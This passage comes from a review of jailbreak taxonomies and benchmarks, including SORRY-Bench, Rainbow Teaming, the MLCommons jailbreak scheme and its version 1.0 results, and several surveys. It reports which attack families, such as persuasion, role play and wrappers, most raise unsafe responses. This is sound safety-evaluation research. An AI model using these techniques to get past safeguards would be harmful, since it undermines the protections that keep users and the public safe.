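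GCG is an exception to that rule. It needs no seeds, but the combined defences cut its success rate to 2 per cent, mainly because its strings are so improbable. The perplexity filter alone cut the rate from 57 to 9 per cent but had no effect on PAIR, which belongs to the same group. An attack's survival depended on its text being both varied and natural, which grouping by search method only partly predicts.

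How well a group of attacks works also depends on the subject of the question. On Llama 3.1, LAA was the strongest attack overall, but it never succeeded on questions about terrorism, where Zulu translations succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to particular English phrases, which LAA leaves intact and translation removes.

### Changing the wording of a fixed request

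Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, start from requests instead of attack programs. They wrote or adapted 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 harm categories, and phrased all of them as commands. They then produced 20 altered versions of each request, which they call linguistic mutations, for a further 8,800 prompts. The mutations fall into four groups:

- Six writing styles: question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play and misspellings.
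- Five persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues, such as a logical appeal or an expert's endorsement.
- Four encodings: ASCII codes, Morse code and two letter-substitution ciphers, Caesar and Atbash.
- Five languages: Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, simplified Chinese and French.

GPT-4 rewrote the requests for the writing styles and persuasion techniques, and Google Translate translated them into the other languages. A small model trained on human labels judges whether each response substantially helps with the original request. Any other response, including nonsense, counts as a refusal. Responses are compared with the original request because a rewrite may make it milder.

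The table gives results for four of the eight models tested with mutations. The top row shows the percentage of plain requests that each model fulfilled, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 30% | 22% | 18% | 67% |
| Question | +2 | +2 | −1 | −13 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
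| Role play | +5 | −4 | 0 | +30 |
| Misspellings | +5 | +8 | +12 | +2 |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +38 | +67 | +13 |
| Evidence-based persuasion | +52 | +23 | +49 | +5 |
| Caesar cipher | +16 | −21 | −18 | −67 |
| Morse code | −20 | −21 | −18 | −65 |
| Malayalam | −4 | +38 | +55 | −58 |
| French | +2 | +5 | +8 | +7 |

Persuasion had the most consistent effect, raising the fulfilment rate in 39 of 40 pairings of a technique with a model and leaving it unchanged in the other. Technical terms raised the rate on all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Encodings almost always lowered it, because most models couldn't read the encoded request or follow the instructions. Only GPT-4o fulfilled more requests in encoded form, and only in ASCII and the Caesar cipher. A lower rate therefore doesn't show that a model's safety training covers ciphers. Mistral's rate, for example, fell from 67 per cent to zero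 under the Caesar cipher because the model failed at the task.

The effect of language depended even more on the model. Malayalam raised the rate by 21 to 55 points on four models and lowered it by 27 to 58 points on three, while GPT-4o's rate changed by only four points. The average change across the eight models is approximately zero, so a single figure for "translation" would be misleading.

The starting rates also limit how much a mutation can change each result. Mistral already fulfilled 67 per cent of plain requests, so no mutation could raise its rate by more than 33 points. Llama 3 8B started at 22 per cent, so no mutation could lower its rate by more than 22 points. The small effect of persuasion on Mistral is due partly to this ceiling and partly to the technique.

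### Where role play belongs

SORRY-Bench lists role play as a writing style, alongside slang and misspellings. Most of the schemes described so far place it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues classify it as pretending, Giarrusso and colleagues group it with fiction, and Wei and colleagues explain it by competing objectives. SORRY-Bench took its five writing styles other than "question" from an earlier method for generating prompts, whose list of attack styles already included both role play and misspellings.

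Because "writing styles" includes role play, an average for the group would combine a change to the situation the prompt describes with changes to its spelling and vocabulary. Role play added 19 points on Vicuna, 30 on Mistral and 28 on OpenChat, another open model, while misspellings had little effect on those three. On the other five models, role play changed the results by no more than eight points either way.

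The test also uses a particular kind of role play, in which GPT-4 rewrote each request after seeing a few examples. The personas that people share online are long, detailed templates, so the five-point gain from these rewrites on GPT-4o is weak evidence of how well a DAN prompt would have worked on the same model.

### A grid of styles and risks

The list of styles came from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which used it to generate varied prompts automatically. Its grid combines ten attack styles with ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program repeatedly takes a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it for a different cell, and sends the result to the target model. Another model compares the target's response with its response to that cell's current prompt, and the prompt that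 produced the more unsafe response stays in that cell.

This grid is a good way to keep a test set from concentrating on a few styles or subjects. It is less suitable for measuring which styles work best, because the program keeps only the winner in each cell and changes the request along with the style, so two prompts in different styles may ask for different things. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the final prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Those figures measure the share of cells the search filled with a working prompt, not how often an attempt in a given style succeeds.

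The style labels are uncertain too. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell before a model rewrites the prompt, then store the result there without checking it with a classifier, partly because a classifier could be wrong. A prompt is therefore in the role-play row because a model was told to write it as role play. One of the two automatic measures of success checks whether the response falls in the intended risk category, but there is no similar check on style.

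The researchers also note that the categories are "not mutually exclusive", so one effective prompt could fill many cells with small changes. To reduce this, they reject about 24 per cent of all rewrites for being too similar to the prompt they came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the prompts were much more alike. The filter compares a prompt only with its immediate source, so a technique from an earlier prompt can still end up in a cell with a different label.

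Prompts found for one target model often failed on another, so a prompt's style and risk category are not enough to predict whether it will work. Prompts found for Llama 3 8B succeeded 82 per cent of the time on Mistral 7B, but those found for Mistral 7B succeeded only 1 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B.

The researchers also applied their method to cybersecurity, with a grid of prompt length against ten tactics from MITRE, an organisation that catalogues hackers' methods. They also call these tactics an "attack style", but a tactic such as exfiltration (stealing data from a system) describes the hacker's goal, which makes it closer to a harm category in jailbreak terms.

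A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps the two axes but allows several prompts in each cell instead of one, so researchers can see how much prompts with the same labels differ. However, the program admits only prompts that pass a minimum score. Its cells therefore still contain few failures, and researchers can't use them to calculate a success rate for attempts in each style.

### What a fixed request can isolate

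SORRY-Bench comes closest to an experiment on prompt types. It uses the same 440 requests in every version, so differences between versions can't come from the subject. This is a clear improvement on the Rainbow Teaming grid, where request and style change together.

This design doesn't isolate the effect of a whole category, because each result applies only to the particular rewrites tested. Prefix injection, for example, lost most of its effect on GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues gave it a neutral opening, so the rate a benchmark reports for it would depend heavily on which version the testers included. To estimate a category's effect, testers would need to try several independently written variants of each technique and report how much the results vary. SORRY-Bench partly does this with five persuasion techniques, all of which had large effects on most models, but these are only five of 40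 such techniques, and GPT-4 wrote all the prompts.

Outsiders also need to see the variants to judge whether they are typical. Xie and colleagues explain how they made their variants. Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons attack set to stop developers from training models on it and to avoid spreading usable attacks. Those are good reasons, but readers then have to trust that the chosen attack represents its category.

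Changing one thing at a time also leaves out combinations. A SORRY-Bench prompt may be in Tamil or contain a logical appeal, but not both. Many shared prompts combine techniques, as do the strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues tested. Adding up the separate effects wouldn't reliably estimate the effect of such prompts. On Mistral, for example, role play added 30 points and technical terms added 16, but the total increase could not exceed 33.

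## The MLCommons scheme, which gives each attack one category

MLCommons designed its own categories before running tests, whereas SORRY-Bench and Rainbow Teaming mostly borrowed their lists of attack styles. Version 0.7 of its jailbreak programme, from February 2026, contains a category scheme but no success rates, and MLCommons stressed in the announcement that it was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues explain in the version 0.7 paper that they left out success rates because they had not yet measured how reliably their automated judge handled each kind of attack, and they thought that results without this information could mislead readers. Version 1.0, from October 2026, uses the scheme to test eight models.

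### Complaints about earlier schemes

MLCommons' own *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced version 0.5, sorted attacks on text models into template-based, encoding-based and optimization-based. Templates and encodings are features of a prompt's text, while optimization is a way of finding a prompt, so a template optimised by a program would fit two of the three groups. Maple and colleagues criticise the version 0.5 labels as largely ad hoc and say that users could not learn from them which kinds of manipulation a model resisted.

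They found similar faults in other published schemes. Where categories overlap, two people may label the same prompt differently. Some schemes mix broad risk labels with narrow technique labels, which makes it hard to draw a balanced sample of attacks. Others give no clear rules for placing attacks, so researchers who add new ones may have to relabel old ones. The success rates from successive releases then describe different groups of prompts.

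Maple and colleagues turned these complaints into six requirements:

- The scheme covers only attacks that fit in a single prompt to a finished model.
- Its top level sorts attacks by how they work, rather than by the harm they cause.
- Each prompt belongs to exactly one category at the lowest level.
- Each branch divides by a single criterion.
- Each category has concrete prompts that a tester can run.
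- The categories cover the main families of attack.

They then checked eight earlier frameworks against the list. HackAPrompt met two requirements, and the training-domain scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues met one. The best of the eight met three, while the MLCommons scheme met all six. The researchers wrote the requirements for their own benchmark and graded their own scheme, so the comparison shows only that the other schemes had different purposes. For example, a scheme designed to allow several labels per attack fails the third requirement.

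### How the researchers built it

The researchers built the scheme in eleven stages. They first decided that every division in it must be based on how the attacker alters a single prompt to make the model break its safety rules. They then searched Google Scholar, two publishers' databases, a preprint server and curated lists on GitHub for attacks from 2015 to 2025. They kept English-language sources that described an attack in enough detail to place it. Under a separate rule, they included attacks that had become prominent in the press, among practitioners or with standards bodies. They classified reusable types of attack, so many prompts built on one template count once. This avoids the problem with the online collections, which counted each variant of DAN separately.

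Next they drafted four families from existing knowledge and tried to place every collected attack in the draft. When an attack fitted two categories or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change they sorted the whole collection again. They stopped when a full round required no changes, every category had a real example and every attack had exactly one category.

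Placing each attack in only one category was a condition for stopping the procedure, so it is not independent evidence that the category boundaries are clear. Testing whether they are clear would require having people outside the project label new attacks and comparing their answers.

### Four families and eight categories

Each of the four families has two categories:

- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Plain perturbations are edits that a person makes to one prompt, from altered letters to a paraphrase. Transfer text perturbations are rewordings or added strings that an attacker develops for reuse on many requests or models.
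- Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented or packaged. Encoding and Unicode tricks include Base64, ASCII codes and invisible characters. Wrappers and schemas put the request inside a structured container, such as JSON or the formatting language Markdown.
- Overt carriers make the attack openly, in ordinary language. Direct override patterns order the model to ignore its rules. Role-play and template jailbreaks give the model an unrestricted persona or a reusable set of new rules.
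- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together. Content framing and deception surrounds the harmful request with a harmless-looking context. Fragment assembly splits a request and recombines the pieces, and it also includes programs that search for an effective arrangement.

The seventeen lowest-level categories, called leaves, divide these further. Plain perturbations, for example, have one leaf for changes to single characters and another for local paraphrase. Transfer text perturbations have one for trigger strings and one for paraphrases that work across models.

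The category names can mislead a reader who knows other schemes. MLCommons treats leetspeak and look-alike letters as character edits and puts them under perturbation, while it puts Base64 and invisible characters under encoding. Wei and colleagues put leetspeak and Base64 under the same failure mode. A score for "encoding" in the MLCommons benchmark therefore leaves out some disguises that other researchers would include.

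Maple and colleagues want a prompt's category to depend only on what a reader can observe in it, but the division within perturbation breaks this rule. Plain and transfer perturbations differ in how the attacker made the text and whether it was meant for reuse. The same paraphrase could belong to either, depending on whether a person or an automated pipeline wrote it. Damianakis and Psounis also note that the scheme mixes the construction of prompts with automated search, and they leave its entry for prompt optimization and search out of PIAtlas. A string that a program found by trial and error could be classed as a trigger string under perturbation or as the result of a search under composition.

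The scheme excludes multi-turn attacks, instructions planted in documents, and attacks that use other languages. Excluding other languages conflicts with the sixth requirement, which lists translation among the strategies a scheme should cover. It also leaves out attacks that had large effects on some models in SORRY-Bench. Persuasion has no category of its own. An appeal to evidence or authority would most naturally count as content framing, the only category without a score in version 1.0.

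### The dominant mechanism

Maple and colleagues assign each attack to the leaf category for its dominant mechanism, meaning the primary way it gets unsafe intent past the model's guardrails. They use one label per attack so that each failure has a single name and results stay comparable between releases. They leave out prompts that combine techniques with no clearly dominant one, reserving them for a later version of the scheme.

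Giving each attack one category makes the classification rule easier to follow but reduces coverage. It would be hard to name the dominant device in the strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues tried, whereas a scheme that allows several labels per attack could record every device.

The earlier prompt places a harmful question inside a story, casts the model as a character without rules and disguises one word with a cipher. Perturbation is the easiest family to rule out, because its definition excludes large-scale reframing and here a whole story surrounds the request. That leaves encoding for the cipher, content framing for the story and role-play for the character. The cipher hides only one word. The story supplies a harmless-looking context, but the character openly releases the model from its rules, which is typical of an overt carrier. A person working from the text would probably choose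 role-play and templates.

An experiment might point to a different category. If the model refuses when a tester removes the cipher but still answers when the tester removes the character, then the cipher got the request through and the prompt belongs under encoding. Another model might react the opposite way. If removing either device alone stopped the attack, neither would dominate and the prompt would fall outside the scheme.

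A tester who labels prompts by their text can work quickly and use the same labels for every model, as a benchmark requires. But each label then records the prompt's most prominent device, so a high score for role-play doesn't prove that role-play caused the unsafe answers, especially if the prompts also contained other devices.

### Requests, models and attacks in version 1.0

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues drew their requests from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. They ran these on twelve models and kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two. Within each harm category, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each category that were short, clear and easy to transform, for a total of 264 requests across eleven categories. They dropped the category for specialised advice,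 such as medical or legal advice, because the safety standard requires only a disclaimer, which an attacker would ignore.

This procedure favours requests that most models handle safely but a few do not, so the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests applies to this selected set, not to harmful requests in general.

The researchers selected models by their number of downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. They planned to test ten, but changes at the hosting service left eight:

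- Three "accessible" models, with up to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 3N E4B from Google, LFM2-24B-A2B from Liquid AI and Qwen 2.5 7B Turbo from Alibaba.
- Five large models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and MiniMax M2.7.

All eight models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Using them let MLCommons control who kept copies of its prompts and avoid terms of service that may forbid such tests. The results therefore don't cover models that companies offer only through their own services.

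The twelve attacks came from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Many have adjustable settings, so the researchers tried a range of documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. The scores therefore reflect well-tuned versions of the attacks, and typical versions would probably do worse.

Qwen 2.5 7B Turbo was one of the three models used for tuning and also one of the eight under test. One attack also used a version of the same model to write its prompts. Maple and colleagues noticed this overlap only after running the tests. They kept both the model and the attack, and acknowledge that the result for Qwen may overstate its weakness.

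### The Resilience Gap

Goel and colleagues introduced the Resilience Gap in version 0.5, and version 1.0 defines it as

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of responses that the judge finds safe. Unsafe responses rose overall from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, so the safe share fell from 88.92 to 81.35 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A negative gap means that a model gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

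The judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most harm categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A response that fulfils a harmful request as though it were routine scores 2 for legitimization even if its content would be of little practical use. This standard is looser than the one in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*

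The average gap differed greatly between the two groups of models. The three accessible models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally in the overall figure, the five large models must have averaged close to zero. Three of them had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary because they tested so few models.

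The gap also varied with the subject of the request. Under attack, unsafe responses rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crimes and from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent for sexual content. Each harm category has only 192 plain responses, from 24 requests put to eight models, so the 1.56 per cent baseline for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. The rates under attack for all eleven harm categories lie within eight points of one another. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more refusal behaviour to bypass on the requests that models refuse most often.

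MLCommons also gives each model a grade, for which it divides the model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference model:

S* = S_model / S_ref

The reference is the accessible model with the second-best result on plain requests. Ratios up to 0.5 are graded "very good", those between 0.5 and 1.5 "good", those from 1.5 up to 3 "fair", and anything higher "poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1 per cent, regardless of the reference's rate. Since MLCommons uses the same judge for every model, dividing by a reference should cancel some of the judge's errors, but it doesn't cancel errors that affect one model more than another.

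### Unsafe responses by attack category

The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the eight models.

| Attack category | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, for comparison | 11.08% |
| Role-play and template jailbreaks | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | 12.0–14.9% |
| Direct override patterns | 12.0–14.9% |
| Plain perturbations | 12.0–14.9% |
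| Transfer text perturbations | 12.0–14.9% |
| Content framing and deception | No score |

Maple and colleagues plot the result for fragment assembly in a chart but don't discuss it in their text. Content framing has no score because they dropped its only attack when the judge couldn't handle it. The remaining eleven attacks cover seven categories, so at least three categories have only one attack each, though the researchers don't disclose which.

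The rate for role-play may therefore reflect one or two tuned templates, and another template could score quite differently, as different versions of DAN did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The category scores also include results from attacks other than the chosen ones, because the researchers replaced invalid prompts with prompts from another attack in the same category. They don't say how often they did this.

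Maple and colleagues take the results to suggest that a legitimising story or a structured container works better than changing the surface of the text. The gap of about 18 points between the top two categories and the next makes this plausible for these models and attacks. The order of the other four is not informative, because their rates are within three points of one another and only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

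Low scores for encoding may not reflect good safety training. Maple and colleagues point out that some models may have failed to decode the requests, as most did with the ciphers in SORRY-Bench. We can't separate the two explanations using the average for all eight models, and MLCommons withholds each model's results by category. Those results would also show whether role-play worked on the large models or mainly on the three small ones.

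### How often the judge was wrong

To check the automated judge, people labelled 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. The judge missed 16.4 per cent of the responses that people considered unsafe and flagged 37.9 per cent of those they considered safe. The researchers had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. They say both rates are above their target.

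The judge's two error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9 per cent of all safe responses, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9 per cent. Yet every rate in the table is lower, including the one for role-play. The sample that people labelled was probably harder to judge than the benchmark's responses, many of which may be plain refusals. A reader therefore can't use the error rates to correct the published scores.

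The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final judgement but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. One person labelled the other 819. The sample also contains no responses to two attacks that the researchers added later, so the judge's accuracy on those is unmeasured.

The judge's errors could affect the ranking of categories if they are more common for some attacks than others. Role-play tends to produce stories and encoding tends to produce coded text, and Maple and colleagues say that both are harder to judge than ordinary answers. In the version 0.7 paper, they made assessing the judge separately for each family of attack a condition for the next benchmark. But the version 1.0 report gives the judge's two error rates only for all attacks together.

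The error rates also led MLCommons to withhold results for individual models on individual harm categories. It decided that these results are sensitive enough to need margins of error, which it couldn't calculate properly because the judge gives only a yes or no.

### Version 0.5 and the next release

The overall gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points for text models, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. In the version 1.0 report, Maple and colleagues warn against taking the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

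The accessible models' mean gap of about 21 points is close to the earlier figure, so the lower overall result may come largely from adding large models with small or negative gaps. But so much else changed at the same time that the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

For the next release, version 1.1, Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of responses with human labels, a new judge and attacks from more of the scheme's leaves. They also intend to draw requests from a private set, which would make it harder for developers to train models on the test. A further experiment may separate refusals triggered by the harmful request from those triggered by the jailbreak's style, which would help explain the negative gaps.

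## How surveys and standards group attacks

Surveys of the research literature classify the methods described in papers, rather than individual prompts like those in shared collections. One method can produce thousands of prompts that look quite different. Papers usually focus on how the method searches for a working prompt, what access it needs and whether a second model helps. Surveys therefore tend to categorize methods by search method and model access, while MLCommons sorts mostly by what a reader can see in the text.

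### Five types of method in JailbreakZoo

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, review attacks on language models and on models that also process images. They announce seven types of jailbreak, but their headings list eight, of which five apply to language models:

- Gradient-based methods use a model's gradients to adjust the prompt, as GCG does.
- Evolutionary methods develop prompts with genetic algorithms.
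- Demonstration-based methods use a fixed prompt, such as DAN, that tells the model how to respond whatever the question is.
- Rule-based methods rewrite the harmful part of a request by set rules, for example by substituting words or turning it into code.
- Multi-agent methods have several language models cooperate to improve a prompt, as PAIR does.

Gradient-based, evolutionary and multi-agent methods differ in how someone finds a prompt, while demonstration-based and rule-based methods differ mainly in what the finished prompt contains. Similar prompts can therefore fall into different categories. For example, Jin and colleagues classify DAN as demonstration-based but a genetic algorithm that starts from hand-written DAN prompts as evolutionary, even though an original DAN prompt and an evolved one might read as two versions of the same role-play.

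The evolutionary type also includes methods with no genetic algorithm. One is DRA (Disguise and Reconstruction Attack), which hides a request and has the model reassemble it. It would fit better under rule-based methods. Another only changes the target's generation settings and needs no attack prompt. The gradient-based type includes PAL, which attacks a black-box model by using a second, accessible model as a guide, so readers can't tell from the label "gradient-based" whether the attacker needs access to the target's internals.

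### Stage, level and access

*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) classifies each attack by both "impact" and "visibility". Impact covers the stage at which the attack takes place (training, or inference, when people use the model) and the level it acts on (prompt, inference or model). Visibility separates white-box from black-box attacks, then divides each group into attacks on text models, multimodal models and agents. GCG, for example, is a white-box attack at the inference stage and the model level.

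Mao and colleagues classify attacks by both stage and level. This records more than a single list of types does, but the levels are hard to apply. "Inference" is the name of both a stage and a level. The prompt level covers disguises such as translation and word replacement, while the inference level covers requests wrapped in stories, tables or code, even though the attacker changes only the text sent to the model in both cases.

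The training stage covers planting hidden triggers, tampering with training data or parameters, and training a model to copy an unrestricted one. These categories don't apply to prompts, because the attacker changes the model itself.

Some examples also don't match their categories. Mao and colleagues cite an attack called Stop Reasoning as an example of copying an unrestricted model during training, but they later describe it as bypassing a model's reasoning during inference. Their list of black-box jailbreaks includes Shen and colleagues' study of shared prompts and a defensive framework for detecting AI impersonators in live conversations. The number of entries in each category is therefore not a reliable count of attack methods.

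### Sorting by weakness

In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng object that most surveys classify attacks by how people carry them out and explain little about why they succeed. They argue that this leaves defenders reacting to each new attack, with no good basis for judging which weaknesses are most serious or predicting the next attack. Their own survey labels 43 methods from 36 papers under two schemes.

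The technical scheme first asks whether a weakness comes from training or from the way a model generates text. It then distinguishes four types of attack:

- Out-of-distribution attacks use forms of text that are rare in the training data, much as in mismatched generalization.
- Implicit pattern attacks exploit human-like behaviour that the model learned from common text, such as adopting a persona or deferring to authority.
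- Attention dilution attacks surround the harmful words with long or distracting material.
- Prefix dependency attacks steer the opening of the reply, as prefix injection does.

The operational scheme records whether an attack takes one query or many, whether its text reads naturally, which models it depends on, and whether a language model writes or judges the prompts. Zhou and colleagues use these features to assess how practical an attack is and how long it is likely to keep working.

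They also write a formula for each type of attack. For attention dilution, the degree of dilution is

D = (|T(x)| / |x|) × (attention on distracting tokens / attention on harmful tokens)

where x is the original request, T(x) is the altered prompt and the bars denote length. If the ratio of lengths dominates, the attack is a "context extension". If the ratio of attention dominates, it is a "context contamination". Zhou and colleagues didn't run the attacks to measure these ratios, and in practice the division separates few methods. Their table gives 28 of the 43 methods a dilution label. Twenty have both forms, eight have only extension, and none has only contamination. They acknowledge that methods often use both, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributes.

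At its lowest level, the scheme again classifies attacks by search method and access. It divides implicit pattern attacks into "search-based" and "learning-based", and prefix dependency attacks by white-box, grey-box (partial) or black-box access. It labels GCG a search-based implicit pattern attack, although GCG's meaningless strings don't resemble a persona or an appeal to authority. The label seems to be based more on the search procedure than on the weakness being exploited.

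Zhou and colleagues then tested which technical and operational labels occur together, using a correlation that equals 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that always coincide. Search-based implicit pattern attacks correlated with repeated querying at 0.57. White-box prefix dependency correlated with unnatural text at 0.57 and with targeting closed models at −0.53. These results mostly follow from the definitions, since a search usually needs repeated queries and gradients require access to the model. Zhou and colleagues also warn that later methods often build on earlier ones, so the 43 methods are not independent observations.

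### Separate lists for techniques and vulnerabilities

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, covers 272 papers on attacks, defences, benchmarks and datasets. It was first released in October 2025 and revised in July 2026. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey in security research. The paper contains three linked lists of attacks, defences and the vulnerabilities that attacks exploit.

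The attack list divides methods by access to the model. Black-box methods modify the prompt, search with feedback from the target, use other language models, work over several turns, or exploit a known vulnerability. White-box methods change the model itself or use its internals to search for a prompt. The techniques for modifying the prompt are encoding, substituting words, splitting up a request and concealing its intent.

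Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies, whereas Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, assign each of 34 methods to one of seven types by its dominant mechanism. These types are defined by different kinds of features. "Logprob-based" attacks use signals such as the target's probabilities or gradients, "LLM-based" attacks use another model to write prompts, "multi-round" attacks take several turns, and "template-based" attacks start from a set of complete prompts.

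The table shows how four of the surveys classify the same methods. AutoDAN is the genetic algorithm that starts from DAN prompts, and GPTFUZZER repeatedly alters hand-written jailbreak templates. The table gives only the main types for Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Jin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient-based | Logprob-based | White-box optimization | Implicit pattern, prefix dependency |
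| AutoDAN | Evolutionary | Logprob-based | White-box optimization | Implicit pattern, attention dilution, prefix dependency |
| GPTFUZZER | Evolutionary | Template-based | Heuristic search, LLM-generated | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |
| PAIR | Multi-agent | LLM-based | LLM-generated | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |

AutoDAN and GPTFUZZER both develop new prompts from ones that people wrote. Jin et al. group them together, but Xu et al. and Hong et al. group AutoDAN with GCG, whose output is unreadable, because AutoDAN and GCG both use the target model's internals. Zhou et al. list AutoDAN twice, as white-box when the attacker searches for prompts on the target model and as black-box when the attacker uses those prompts on a different model.

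The list of vulnerabilities is meant to describe the model instead of the attack procedure, but several of its nine entries, such as psychological manipulation, fictional scenarios and role-play, describe what an attacker does. Another entry, conditional compliance, covers models that give unsafe answers only under specific conditions, which is true of almost any successful jailbreak. Hong and colleagues assign this label to both GCG and GPTFUZZER. They don't give GPTFUZZER the role-play label, although it starts from hand-written templates, and most such templates shared online cast the model as a character. They caution that their labels don't establish what caused an attack to succeed.

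They also tested 20 of the attacks, and the results suggest that the attacks within each group vary too much for the groups to be ranked. On black-box models, attacks that transform the prompt seemed to have an advantage of 2.3 percentage points, but this became a disadvantage of 1.7 points without CodeChameleon, which encrypts requests. On white-box models, attacks that use another language model had an advantage of 3.9 points, which became a disadvantage of 2.0 points without GPTFUZZER.

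One method name may cover more than one attack. ABJAttack uses an assistant model to write part of the prompt. It succeeded on 27 per cent of requests to the open model Qwen3-8B with one assistant and on 61 per cent with another.

### JailbreakDB

Hong and colleagues also released JailbreakDB, which combines prompts from earlier datasets. It has 445,752 jailbreak entries from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless ones from 14 sources. Each entry has a system prompt, a user prompt, a label for whether it is a jailbreak, its source, and a "tactic" label.

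The tactic label is 1 if someone has disguised the request with any technique, such as a template, an encoding or role-play, and 0 if not. It doesn't identify the technique, so the dataset can't show how often each category in the attack list occurs. The source only partly makes up for this, because it may name an attack method, a dataset or a collection of several datasets.

JailbreakDB, unlike MLCommons, counts plain harmful requests as jailbreaks, though users can remove them with the tactic label. Researchers who train a detector on all the "jailbreak" entries would be training it to recognise both harmful subjects and the ways requests are disguised.

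Users can't look up success rates for the prompts in JailbreakDB, because the attack test results are in a separate dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval, and the main tests used a different set of 100 requests. Before using JailbreakDB to compare categories, researchers would have to label the techniques in a sample of its prompts and check whether independent readers agreed on the labels.

### Attacks that take several turns

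Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, sort attacks by how the attacker spreads a harmful aim across one or more conversations, which they call the organization of intent. Rao and colleagues also record intent, but they mean the result the attacker wants.

In their general model, an attacker updates a strategy at each turn, writes a message for each open conversation and reads the replies. A judge then scores the result. The attack succeeds if the score s_t reaches a threshold τ at some turn t within the limit of N turns. Li and colleagues distinguish four ways of organizing intent, and an attack may have more than one:

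- Dialogue escalation moves a conversation gradually towards the harmful request.
- Strategy refinement keeps the goal fixed and changes the approach in response to the model's replies.
- Trajectory branching runs several conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
- Session splitting divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers outside them.

They count an attack as branching only if information from different conversations influences what the attacker does next, so generating several prompts independently isn't enough.

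Li and colleagues' categories also differ in how much of the interaction a defender needs to see. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss an escalating conversation, whose aim becomes clear only from the whole exchange. If an attacker splits the goal among sessions, even a complete record of one conversation may look harmless, and the defender has to link several. Li and colleagues tested representative escalation and refinement attacks and found evidence that how intent was organized mattered more than matched increases in conversation length or number of queries. They analysed branching and splitting but ran no comparable experiments on them.

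Schemes limited to single prompts leave out the order of messages and the attacker's reactions to replies. If someone labelled each message in an escalating conversation separately, the early ones would probably count as ordinary questions. A fixed set of prompts also can't represent an attacker who adapts each message to the model's last reply. MLCommons excludes such attacks from its scheme. Hong and colleagues include two categories for them but test only single-turn prompts.

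Surveys can also mistake rounds of a search for turns of a conversation. PAIR sends the target one rewritten prompt after another, but Hong and colleagues note that queries in such a search don't form a continuing conversation. Yet Zhou and colleagues label PAIR as context extension, saying that its conversation history accumulates, and Mao and colleagues cite it as a "jailbreak chain", in which an attacker leads the model step by step into a sensitive subject. If only the rewriting model keeps the history, each attempt reaches the target as a new prompt.

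### Schemes from standards and security bodies

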